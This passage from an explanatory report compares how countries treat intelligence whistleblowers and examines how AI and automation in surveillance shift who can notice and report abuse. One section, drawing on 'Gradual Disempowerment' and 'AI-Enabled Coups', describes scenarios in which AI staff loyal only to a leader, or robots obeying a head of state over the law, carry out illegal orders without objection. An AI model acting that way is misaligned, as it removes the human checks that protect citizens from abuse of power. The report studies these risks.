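The government had a serious argument. The two men were accused of helping a foreign state, and an agency could hardly function if its officers did that whenever they disliked an operation. But that state, Timor-Leste, was also the alleged victim of ASIS's spying, and the Inspector-General had no power to reopen a treaty. Australia and Timor-Leste signed a new treaty in 2018 that gave Timor-Leste most of the revenue from the largest gas field. The bugging claim was one source of pressure for it, though probably not the only one.

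David McBride, a military lawyer who served in Afghanistan, fared worse. He complained within the defence department and then gave classified documents to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. In 2017 the ABC used them to report that Australian special forces had killed unarmed Afghans. McBride's own complaint had instead been that commanders were investigating soldiers too aggressively. A military inquiry later found credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people.

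McBride wanted to argue that his duty to the public outweighed his orders. The judge ruled that he had no such duty in law, and McBride pleaded guilty. In May 2024 the judge sentenced him to five years and eight months, with no chance of parole for 27 months. By then no Australian court had convicted a soldier over the killings. An appeal court upheld the sentence in 2025. Dreyfus, who had ended Collaery's prosecution, had declined to end McBride's, saying he would use the power only in very unusual circumstances.

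The Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 protects Australian officials who report wrongdoing, and sometimes those who go to the press after an internal report fails. The protection for press disclosures excludes intelligence information. Parliament improved the act in 2023, and independent members introduced a bill in 2025 to create a separate whistleblower protection authority. But at the start of 2026, intelligence staff still had no lawful way to take a failed complaint to a journalist.

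### Canada's public interest defence

Canada added a public interest defence to its secrets law in 2001. The defence is for people "permanently bound to secrecy", including staff of the main intelligence agencies. A defendant must first show that she acted to expose a crime that she reasonably believed someone had committed, or was about to commit, while working for the government. The court then decides whether the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. It considers how serious the crime was, how much harm the disclosure risked, whether she revealed more than she needed to, and whether she had a reasonable alternative.

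She must also have raised the matter twice before going public, first with the head of her department or the deputy attorney general. If she gets no response within a reasonable time, she has to take it to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, the independent body that reviews Canada's intelligence work, and wait again. The court can excuse these steps only if she had to speak out to prevent death or serious injury.

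These conditions rule out many of the disclosures Americans remember, because surveillance can violate privacy or exceed an agency's powers without anyone committing a crime. The waiting rule is even stricter. Read literally, the act gives the defence only to someone who has received no response, so a prompt letter saying nothing is wrong would seem to block the defence, even if the letter is mistaken. A court might read the rule more generously, but no court has yet had to interpret it.

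The people Canada has convicted under the act were not trying to expose abuse. Jeffrey Delisle, a naval officer, sold secrets to Russia and pleaded guilty in 2012. In 2023 a jury convicted Cameron Ortis, a senior police intelligence official, of passing secrets to people the police were investigating. The lack of whistleblower trials might equally mean that Canada's official routes work or that nobody trusts the defence enough to rely on it.

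### Denmark's oversight board and its aftermath

In November 2019, at least one insider gave a large amount of material about the Danish Defence Intelligence Service (FE) to the Danish Intelligence Oversight Board. The board is independent of FE and checks how FE handles information about people in Denmark.

After nine months reviewing the material, the board announced on 24 August 2020 that FE had withheld important information from it and given it false information. It also said that FE had begun operations that broke Danish law, including by collecting and sharing a significant amount of information about Danish citizens. The board gave its detailed findings to the defence minister in a classified report and recommended an outside whistleblower scheme for FE. The government suspended FE's head, Lars Findsen, and several colleagues the same day.

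Danish journalists later reported that the dispute concerned FE's cooperation with the NSA, which had access to internet cables running through Denmark. In 2021 the broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used this access to spy on European politicians, including German Chancellor Angela Merkel.

In December 2021, a government commission set up to examine the affair reported that it had found no basis for criticising FE or the suspended officials over the main allegations. This was nearly the opposite of the board's conclusion. Most of both bodies' reasoning is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which one misunderstood the material. The insider may have been wrong, but the case still shows the Danish arrangement working up to a point. An independent body heard a technical complaint, took it seriously and told the public that a problem existed, without publishing the secrets.

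Days before the commission reported, police arrested Findsen on suspicion of leaking. Prosecutors accused him of revealing state secrets to relatives and journalists, which he denied. He spent about ten weeks in custody. In 2023, after the Supreme Court ruled on how much of the trial could be closed, the intelligence services refused to release the evidence the prosecution needed, and prosecutors dropped the case that November. As in Gun's case, the government found it hard to prosecute an alleged leak without risking the disclosure of more secrets.

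Denmark had earlier convicted Frank Grevil, an analyst at its military intelligence service, FE, for leaking assessments that cast doubt on the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He received a four-month sentence on appeal in 2005. Danish law exempts people who act in an obvious public interest from its ordinary confidentiality offences, but the courts did not accept that this covered Grevil. A year later, a court cited the public interest when it acquitted the journalists who had published his material.

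### A formal procedure in the Netherlands

Dutch law is more explicit than Danish law about what an insider can do. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 empowers the CTIVD, the services' independent review committee, to investigate reports of suspected wrongdoing. Anyone who works or has worked on carrying out the act can file a report, including people outside the agencies. They should normally report the problem internally first, unless it would be unreasonable to expect that of them.

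The committee has direct access to the agencies' systems, which the American intelligence community's inspector general mostly lacks. A separate department of the committee handles complaints and reports of wrongdoing, so the staff who do routine reviews do not have to judge whether they missed something. But the committee can only give the minister its conclusions on a report of wrongdoing, and the minister decides what to do. Few such reports have become public, so it is hard to know how well the procedure works.

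### Bucur and the pencilled registers

Constantin Bucur had access to none of these procedures. In 1996 he worked in a telephone interception unit of the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) in Bucharest, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Affaire Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013). He checked that the recordings were continuous and of good quality, and that each one matched the unit's register of whose telephone it was tapping and for how long.

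The registers worried him. Colleagues had filled them in with pencil and left out the target's real name, the address, the reason for the tap or the prosecutor's authorisation number. The listed owner of a line was sometimes not the real subscriber. Many of the targets were journalists, politicians and business people, and taps on them became more common after a scandal had been in the news.

Bucur could see that something might be wrong without understanding a whole programme, because his job was to check these details. The Brussels order would have been harder for him to spot, since its form was complete and every statement in it was true.

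Bucur said he told his colleagues and the head of his department. The head reprimanded him on the unit commander's instructions, reminded him that he had children to raise, and told him that they would not be the ones to change the order of things. Bucur then approached a member of the parliamentary committee that supervised the SRI. The politician advised him to hold a press conference, because the committee's chairman was close to the SRI's director and would do nothing.

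Romanian law punished officials who failed to report crimes they discovered at work, but it also made it a crime to disclose authorised interceptions or to refuse to carry them out. Bucur took eleven tapes of intercepted calls as proof and took part in a press conference on 13 May 1996 with the politician and members of the nationalist Greater Romania Party. It was an election year, and he accused the SRI of acting as a political police force.

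Military prosecutors opened a case the next day. In 1998 a military court gave Bucur a suspended two-year sentence for theft and for disclosing secret and private information. The court relied on the prosecutors' authorisations for the taps, which Bucur said officials had written afterwards. It refused to examine whether the targets had posed a threat that justified the taps. Bucur lost his last appeal in 2002, by which time he was a member of parliament.

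The European court first considered whether Bucur could have raised the matter another way. It doubted that his superiors would have investigated, because the irregularities concerned their own decisions. It also criticised the politician, who sat on the supervising committee himself, for leaving a private individual to act. It concluded that going directly to the public could be justified in these circumstances.

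It then weighed the public interest, which it thought obvious in a country that had lived under close surveillance during communism. The court asked only whether Bucur had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, and found that the state of the registers gave him some. The Romanian government had refused to hand over the secret part of the court file, so the judges relied on two documents copied by hand by a lawyer for Mircea Toma, a journalist whose home telephone the SRI had tapped. Neither the SRI's request to tap Toma nor the prosecutor's approval gave specific reasons.

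The government did not claim that the disclosure had done the SRI considerable harm, and the court thought the public's interest in learning of illegal conduct outweighed the value of preserving trust in the agency. It accepted that Bucur had acted in good faith, partly because he had gone to a member of the supervising committee before the press. Finally, it found that his punishment, though only a suspended sentence, had damaged his career and could discourage others at the SRI from reporting wrongdoing. The court sided with Bucur on all six factors, and in January 2013 it held that Romania had breached Article 10. It also found that his trial had been unfair.

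Shayler would have done worse under this test. He allegedly took money and went to a newspaper without first trying the official routes, and a court might have found that he disclosed far more than necessary. Under the British act, a judge could consider such differences only at sentencing. The Law Commission accepted that some prosecutions the act permits might breach Article 10, and its proposed defence would have allowed a similar weighing at trial.

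Article 10 is a weak safeguard for insiders deciding whether to speak, because they cannot know beforehand how judges will balance six factors. Bucur also waited almost seventeen years after his press conference for a ruling. *H46-32 Bucur and Toma v. Romania (Application No. 40238/02)* (2024) shows that a Council of Europe committee was still supervising Romania's response to the judgment in December 2024.

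### The countries compared

The table lists prominent cases, including some where the accused was not a whistleblower. An independent recipient is a body outside the agency that can lawfully hear a secret complaint.

| Country | Independent recipient | Public interest defence | Cases prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Investigatory Powers Commissioner, for surveillance matters | None | Shayler, six months in prison; Gun, dropped |
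| Australia | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | None for intelligence staff who go to the press | Witness K, suspended sentence; Collaery, dropped; McBride, five years and eight months |
| Canada | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Yes, to expose a crime, normally after two unanswered complaints | Delisle and Ortis, neither of them a whistleblower |
| Denmark | Intelligence Oversight Board | For ordinary confidentiality offences | Grevil, four months; Findsen, dropped |
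| Netherlands | CTIVD | None specifically for intelligence staff | No well-known whistleblower case |
| Romania in 1996 | A parliamentary committee, which the European court doubted would have been effective | None that the Romanian courts applied | Bucur, suspended sentence, later found to breach Article 10 |

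## Which parts of collection and analysis are now done by machines?

Machines copy intercepted calls and messages and do much of the first sorting. In the past few years analysts have also begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to search, summarise and draft. American rules still require a person to choose each target under Section 702, and officials say that people make the important decisions. It is hard to check how much those people see, because agencies announce AI projects more readily than they describe them.

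When an official says that a human is involved, they may mean any of three arrangements. In assistance, a person reads every result the machine produces. In filtering, the person sees only what the machine passes on. In delegation, the machine acts without anyone approving that particular action. The same program can be used in more than one of these ways. A translation tool assists a linguist who reads every translation, but it becomes part of a filter if she opens only those that contain certain words.

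Suppose the trade consultant in Brussels phones an official at a Belgian ministry. They speak French, mostly about tariffs, and the consultant mentions the senator's aide. The NSA records the call.

### From the telephone line to a transcript

Before that, someone had to choose the consultant's number. An NSA analyst considers what drew her attention to the consultant and what the agency knows about the consultant's location, which she can confirm with classified tools. On paper, at least, the tools only assist her, because she must then judge for herself, from particular facts, that the consultant is a reasonable source of foreign intelligence, as the Texas Law Review note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains.

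Once an analyst has approval, equipment copies the calls without anyone deciding on each one. Agencies have delegated work to machines this way for decades, but it replaced a lot of reading by people. The Church Committee reported that in the last years of SHAMROCK, NSA analysts looked through about 150,000 telegrams a month. Any of those analysts could see what kind of people had sent the telegrams.

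Linguists used to transcribe calls like the consultant's by ear, and people like Constantin Bucur in Bucharest checked that the recordings were complete. The Intercept reported in 2015, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had for years been converting speech into rough text that analysts could search by keyword. The CIA's recent AI projects also include translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises a Politico report.

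The agencies don't publish how often a linguist still listens to the original audio. But Section 702 has some 350,000 targets, and linguists can probably hear only a small part of what they say. For most calls, the rough transcript probably works as a filter. A linguist who opens the consultant's call may still listen to all of it.

### Sorting and searching

GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* describes a common way to sort documents. A trained person reads a sample and marks the important ones. A model learns from those marks and ranks a much larger pile far faster than people could read it.

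This saves analysts much useless reading, but it also changes what they can notice. The woman in the Brussels example grew suspicious because she could compare the whole mailbox with what the head's office asked for. If she had received only a ranked list of the aide's messages, she might never have learned that the agency had cited tariffs to justify the collection.

Language models let analysts search messages by meaning, whereas an ordinary search engine looks up words in an index. A model can turn each message into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages about similar things get similar numbers. It does the same with the analyst's question and retrieves the messages whose numbers are closest. An analyst who asks about European pressure on Washington could find the consultant's call even if neither speaker used any of those words.

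*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that automated tools the CIA and NSA recently gained approval to use on Section 702 data probably work like this. The comparison is an informed guess because the government has blacked out most of the details. Judging by the parts still visible, the CIA's tool seems to process messages as they arrive, then do nothing more until someone enters a query.

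Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans' civil liberties under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs most American spying abroad and requires no warrant. This is plausible because many of the rules apply to a particular act. An FBI employee, for example, needs approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching Section 702 data for an American. A model that summarised everything a surveillance target said in a month might describe an American without anyone having typed that person's name.

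In a related dispute, a judge on the surveillance court has already objected to some of the FBI's filtering tools. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that these tools let staff pick people, including Americans, from lists of those in contact with foreign targets. The lists contain information already retrieved from the larger collection. If picking a name from such a list doesn't count as a search, staff can avoid the approval a search requires. Such tools don't need a language model, so some of what Patel fears could happen with ordinary software.

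The NSA mostly describes its larger ambitions for analysts as future plans. In September 2026, its cybersecurity chief said that tasks which take days or weeks will go "much faster" with AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). But its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency had used AI for decades and that what had changed was the models' ability (GovCIO Media, *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*).

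### Linking the call to other data

An analyst who finds the call interesting will want to know who else the consultant talks to and where the consultant travels. Analysts once pulled these records one by one and drew charts of contacts. Computers have long been able to do this with telephone metadata, and newer tools may add social media posts, location data and an estimate of how someone feels about a topic.

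*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes that British agencies appear to use AI to make sense of huge amounts of public and private data. The group thinks these tools can likely map relationships, predict people's movements and identify intelligence targets. It acknowledges that it pieced this together from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. Such evidence can show what agencies want or have bought, but it can't establish that GCHQ has linked any particular call to anything.

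The heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave firmer evidence in 2024, when they said their agencies were using AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and filter a "sea of data" for key information.

### The CIA's first AI-made report

Analysts increasingly use language models on classified systems to process raw collection and draft reports, according to Feldman's *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), which relies on press coverage from 2024. At a public event on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

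Defense One's account of the speech supports only the claim that AI generated the report. Other outlets went further. The Decoder, following Politico, called it "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that it involved no people. An editor may have read the report before it went out, in which case the AI was still assisting people, though it did more of the work than usual. The figure of 300 projects is also a limited measure of how much AI is used, since a project can be a small trial that nobody uses a year later.

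Ellis was clearer about the future. The CIA plans to add AI "coworkers" to its analysis software, within two years according to Semafor. They would help draft a report's main judgements, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and flag trends for people to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. Within a decade, however, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". The coworkers would mostly assist and filter, but officers could delegate work to the agents, depending on what the officers still have to approve.

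### A false report about a Chinese ship

The coworkers' promised division of labour assumes that the analyst checks the machine's output, but this can fail. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, as Lillis and Cohen revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

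An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which relays a CNN investigation. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format, and sent it out. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that officials examined the underlying information and found the mistake when armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air.

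The story rests on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has commented. If it is right, this was a case of assistance, since the analyst received the chatbot's answer and chose to send it on. But the analyst evidently did not check the answer properly against the evidence, and it was in the standard format, so later readers had no obvious reason to doubt it. People eventually caught the error by going back to the original material, which supports keeping people involved, provided they have the time and access to check.

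Checks on AI results may be uneven. Different parts of the government use different tools, and no single standard governs how they verify the output, according to Hindustan Times. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million military personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI service, within five months.

### From a report to a target

The last stage is proposing action. In the consultant's case, this might mean suggesting the Belgian official's number as the next to monitor. Privacy International thinks AI can likely identify targets of this kind, but American rules still require an analyst to judge each Section 702 target herself.

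Militaries already use software to propose bombing targets. In the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. Israel's army has also used targeting software in Gaza. These systems cut the time people spend finding a target, but they can leave less time to check each one.

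The question of what machines now do became urgent after a missile strike on an Iranian school killed more than 150 people. Sources told CNN that the US military had prepared the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Air Force Times reported that questions about whether a person had verified the target were still unanswered. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. They may well be right, because people have to keep a target database up to date whatever software reads it, but it still matters whether anyone looked at that target before the launch.

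### Assurances and plans

Intelligence agencies are under pressure to adopt AI faster. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told them to buy AI more quickly, and that the NSA planned a reorganisation from October that includes a centre devoted to AI. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that his agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach", according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

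Kosiba gave the firmest assurance, saying that the NSA's use of models "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" that it complies with the law, according to ExecutiveGov. But a person can confirm that a tool follows the rules without reading the messages it discarded. The "key decisions" may also come late in the process. In *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's own journal, a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin describes all intelligence work as decision-makers delegating their senses to an agency. A general who approves a strike makes a key decision even if the report in front of him is the first thing any human has read about the target.

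| Stage | What people did | What machines do now | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and copying | Chose targets and looked through telegrams | Help to locate targets, then copy their messages | Documented: assistance, then delegation |
| Transcription and translation | Listened and typed | Produce rough text and translations | Documented in outline; filtering is likely for most calls |
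| Sorting and searching | Read through the material | Rank documents and search them | Filtering is documented; language models on Section 702 data are an inference |
| Linking | Drew charts of contacts | Map contacts and perhaps movements and moods | Partly documented; newer uses are largely conjecture |
| Drafting | Wrote reports | Write drafts and at least one whole report | Documented; AI "coworkers" in all analysis software are a plan |
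| Proposing targets | Picked them from reports | Generate strike coordinates | Press reports; the extent of human checking is unclear |

### Staff cuts

The agencies have been losing staff while they adopt these tools. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the Trump administration planned to cut about 1,200 positions at the CIA over several years, partly by hiring fewer people, and thousands more at other agencies, including the NSA. That August, Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would shrink the Office of the Director of National Intelligence by more than 40 per cent.

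Neither leader attributed the cuts to AI. Ratcliffe's agency spoke of renewed energy and the administration's priorities, while Gabbard called her office bloated and complained of leaks and politicised intelligence. In 2013, by contrast, the NSA's director said he wanted software to replace most of its system administrators. Kosiba now says AI should enhance the NSA's analysts, not replace them.

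Machines can save labour on the scale of those cuts. Defense One (2025) reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes the military's maps, produced 7,500 maps of Latin America in seven and a half weeks. Its director said the work would once have taken seven and a half years, and credited "good old-fashioned automation".

An agency can also have fewer human readers per target without dismissing anyone. The government estimated that there were 89,138 Section 702 targets in 2013 and almost four times as many in 2025. The number of analysts is secret, but it is very unlikely to have grown nearly as fast.

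## Does automation remove insiders or concentrate them among engineers and administrators?

Automation does both. It removes many of the people who read intercepts or carry out individual orders, and it leaves engineers and administrators with wider access than most of those people had. Technical staff have exposed several large programmes, but they would probably miss an abuse like the Brussels order, which used the normal system and had a valid approval.

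### The case that automation removes the check

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a totalitarian one needs people to staff its security forces. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government that staffed its intelligence services with machines would gain a similar freedom.

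According to Kulveit and colleagues, people in the security forces restrain a government in two ways. They may overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it badly mistreats the communities they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organisation. AI could weaken both restraints, and even leaders who plan no abuse have reasons to want it, because a well-controlled AI system doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. It also doesn't object on grounds of conscience, so a government that bought one to reduce corruption would lose potential objectors too.

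Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes the argument to its extreme. It argues that even dictators now need other people's cooperation, but a leader could have AI staff loyal only to him and develop weapons without workers "who might whistleblow". In one scenario, military robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without being clearly told which comes first. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders, even if their engineers had never meant to enable a coup. This part of the argument is a forecast, since Forethought says these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

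Automation can weaken refusal before anyone loses a job. The Unit 8200 lieutenant could stop the 2003 air strike because it depended on his report of whether the building was occupied. A program that counted the mobile phones in the building might have given his commanders a usable answer, even if it couldn't do the rest of his job or do this part especially well. With such a program, they would no longer have needed him to agree.

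### The case that automation moves the check

The opposing argument is that someone still has to build, configure and maintain the machines, and that these people could refuse or disclose instead. Its best academic support is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), a study of Dutch student grants and traffic fines. The study is about discretion, the freedom officials have in applying a rule, and not about whistleblowing.

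Officials who awarded Dutch student grants once knew many of the students. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s its officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer made the decisions. Eventually students entered their own details, and the office needed fewer clerks.

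The case managers disappeared, but somebody still had to decide what a vague word in the law meant before a computer could apply it. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that this discretion had passed to system designers and the lawyers and policy staff who worked with them. At an intelligence agency, it might pass to the engineers who define the rules software uses to classify a telephone as outside the United States. An engineer who refuses to write an unlawful rule might hold up thousands of cases, rather than the single case affected when an analyst refuses to target a number.

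The comparison with an intelligence agency has limits. Dutch traffic law sets a fixed fine for a given excess speed, which is easy to program, while Section 702 requires an analyst to judge whether a foreigner is likely to have useful intelligence. The need for judgment may keep people involved in targeting for longer. A bigger difference is that students could object to the grant system's decisions, and a court rejected the designers' own interpretation of a rule on travel expenses. People under surveillance rarely get that chance, so a designer's mistake or deliberate distortion could last for years.

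In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens found that computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit claims in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. They write that the people who build these systems have become the new front-line officials, although these builders "never see an individual case". Years of additions to the benefit and tax systems had left the rules so entangled with the rest of the process that even IT experts could not separate them. An engineer can therefore have great influence over a system without knowing what it does to any one person.

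Automation may remove the engineers too, since Zouridis and colleagues expect AI to replace software engineers and data analysts in turn. They also point out that ministers and senior managers must still approve what engineers propose, so an engineer's influence is informal and a manager can overrule it.

### The NSA's plan to cut its administrators

In 2013 the NSA announced a plan that looked like a test of both arguments. On 8 August, two months after the first articles based on Snowden's documents, its director, Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 per cent. The agency wanted to reduce the number of people with access to secrets, according to a Reuters report in HITB's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access*.

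According to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers*, Alexander said that the NSA had people moving data and securing networks, work that machines could probably do better. The agency had started automating this work before Snowden's disclosures but gave it a higher priority afterward. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the staff cuts would come over several years, as the NSA moved its data to a cloud system that needed less manual work.

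The security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) was sceptical of the plan in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, arguing that an agency with so much computing power would need thousands of trusted administrators and that some of them would be whistleblowers. One reader commented on the post that each remaining administrator would control more information, so leaks would be rarer but larger. Another reader thought the plan only shifted the NSA's trust from administrators to software developers.

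No published figures appear to show how many administrators the NSA cut. The best evidence is *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit that the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General conducted at Congress's request. The auditors examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA adopted after Snowden's disclosures. One was to reduce the number of people with privileged access, which means more access than normal work on a system requires. According to NSA records, the agency completed this in July 2013, before Alexander's speech.

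The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the NSA had not reduced its number of privileged users. Before the disclosures, the agency did not know how many it had. It had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it could no longer produce for the auditors. In the summer of 2013, it revoked some users' privileges and required them to reapply with a justification. It reported this as a reduction, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. The number of staff allowed to move data with removable media also rose in the year after the NSA first counted them properly. According to Government Executive (2017), the agency had not fully installed technology to oversee what privileged users did.

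The NSA replied that its networks had to adapt to missions that changed every day and that it had greatly reduced the risk with several layers of protection. The published audit redacts the numbers and measured access rather than jobs, so the agency might have cut administrators while giving privileges to other staff. Even so, the group with unusually wide access grew after the director promised to shrink it. That supports Schneier's doubts, at least about the software of that decade. AI agents that can administer a network on their own would make a similar plan easier to carry out now.

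### Technical staff who leaked or reported

Technical insiders have continued to disclose secrets since 2013, but wide access does not make someone a check on abuse. Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, which gave him access to the reports on Ukraine that he posted in a chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that the unit had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. Teixeira showed off what he learned and did not claim to be exposing an abuse.

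Nathan Laatsch, the technician in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). When he first offered secrets to a friendly foreign government, he wrote that he did not share the Trump administration's values. But he also told the undercover FBI agent who answered him that he was interested in citizenship (Gokmen, 2026, *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*).

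A Justice Department official said Laatsch's crime was "not a form of principled dissent", according to Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026). Laatsch's political disagreement may have been sincere, but he chose his first documents to show the range of material he could access, and nothing made public suggests that they revealed wrongdoing. Under his plea agreement, he will recommend at least 11 years in prison and prosecutors will recommend no more than 18, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. The court is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

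Daniel Berulis and Charles Borges are better examples of technical staff acting as a check. Both worked at civilian agencies and reported concerns about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in January 2025.

Berulis was an IT specialist at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers. In April 2025 he told Congress that DOGE staff had received accounts with almost unlimited permissions, that monitoring tools had stopped working, and that about ten gigabytes of data had left the board's network. He said someone using a Russian internet address had tried to log in to one of the new accounts with the correct password. The board denied that DOGE had had access to its systems and said its investigation had found no breach.

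In August 2025 Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database with personal details of more than 300 million people into cloud storage that lacked independent security checks. The agency said the data was secure. Borges left within days, saying the agency's actions had made his duties impossible to perform. In January 2026 the government admitted in court that DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an unapproved outside server. This was separate from the copy Borges described, but it made his general concern more credible.

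Both men became suspicious when they noticed unusual permissions, missing records and copies of data, much as the concentration argument predicts. Neither needed to handle an individual worker's case or pension claim. Unlike an NSA administrator, both had the protection of the ordinary federal whistleblower laws, and Berulis could discuss his concerns with reporters because the systems were unclassified. Someone who found the same signs on a classified network would have to use the "urgent concern" procedure or risk prosecution.

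### Lavender and the calls in Microsoft's cloud

People who work with automated intelligence can learn how it is used and how often it is wrong, as Israeli disclosures show. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a program called Lavender. It scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants. The officers said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They did so even though the army's own sample had found Lavender wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

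Automation had reduced these approvals almost to a formality, but the people who gave them still learned how the system worked. An agency that keeps a person only to approve a machine's output may therefore keep a possible witness. The accounts are much weaker evidence that such a person can stop the machine, since the officers described the practice after taking part in it.

A source who had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender was troubled that they had included civil defence workers among their examples of Hamas operatives. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could hardly have discovered this, because the error lay in the training examples. This is the clearest case of someone close to the design of an intelligence system seeing a problem that front-line staff could not.

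In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service in Europe. The reporters drew on leaked company documents and accounts from eleven people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was storing such recordings, though it later withdrew some services. One source said Microsoft's staff could easily have guessed, because the unit was asking for space to store enormous amounts of audio.

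Using a supplier had exposed evidence of the surveillance to people outside the army. Moving intelligence work to a commercial cloud can therefore create new insiders even as software replaces old ones. But the new insiders may see very little. Forethought notes in its 2026 policy post that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data from the work their models do. An engineer at the supplier could then know that an agency was using a model heavily but be unable to read its requests.

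### What an engineer can recognise

Engineers and administrators can see where data goes, how much of it there is, who can open it and who changed those permissions. They often can't see whom the agency is interested in or the legal basis for that interest, but they are good at noticing abuses that require someone to build a new connection, copy a whole database or switch off a safeguard. Klein, for example, did not need to know whose messages passed through the splitter to recognize what it did.

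An insider can recognise an unusual arrangement without knowing whether it is a crime. Berulis could not tell from network traffic alone whether someone had authorised a transfer. Snowden had more evidence, but judges had approved the telephone programme he exposed. An engineer who reports a strange data flow may hear that lawyers have cleared it, and she usually cannot check.

Suppose the NSA automated most of the Brussels order. The head of the office would enter the consultant's email address with the same true sentence about tariffs. Software would confirm that the address belonged to a foreigner abroad and start the collection. A language model would then summarise the messages and send the head anything that mentioned the senator's aide, so the analyst who used to read the whole mailbox would no longer need to open it.

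The engineer who maintains this system would see one approved target among hundreds of thousands. She might find the aide's name if she opened the instructions for that summary, but she would have no reason to open them unless something broke. She would be far more likely to notice if the head asked her to remove the foreigner check altogether or to send every senator's correspondence to a private folder.

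She could still see some misuse of individual names. The NSA's MINARET watch list included well-known people such as Muhammad Ali, and an engineer who loaded it into a search system would almost certainly have wondered why a boxer was on it. The aide in the Brussels example is less famous and never appears on a target list.

### Which of the earlier jobs would survive?

The table uses the first three steps of the insider check to show which of the earlier jobs would still be useful in an automated agency. It leaves out the fourth step, finding someone who listens and has the power to act, because that depends mainly on courts, committees and editors.

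| Job | Could they see the abuse? | Could they recognise it? | Could they refuse or report it? | Would the job still provide a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept analyst (Fellwock) | Less often, because software filters the messages | With more difficulty, without the surrounding messages | They could report it, but refusal would rarely stop the work | Much weaker |
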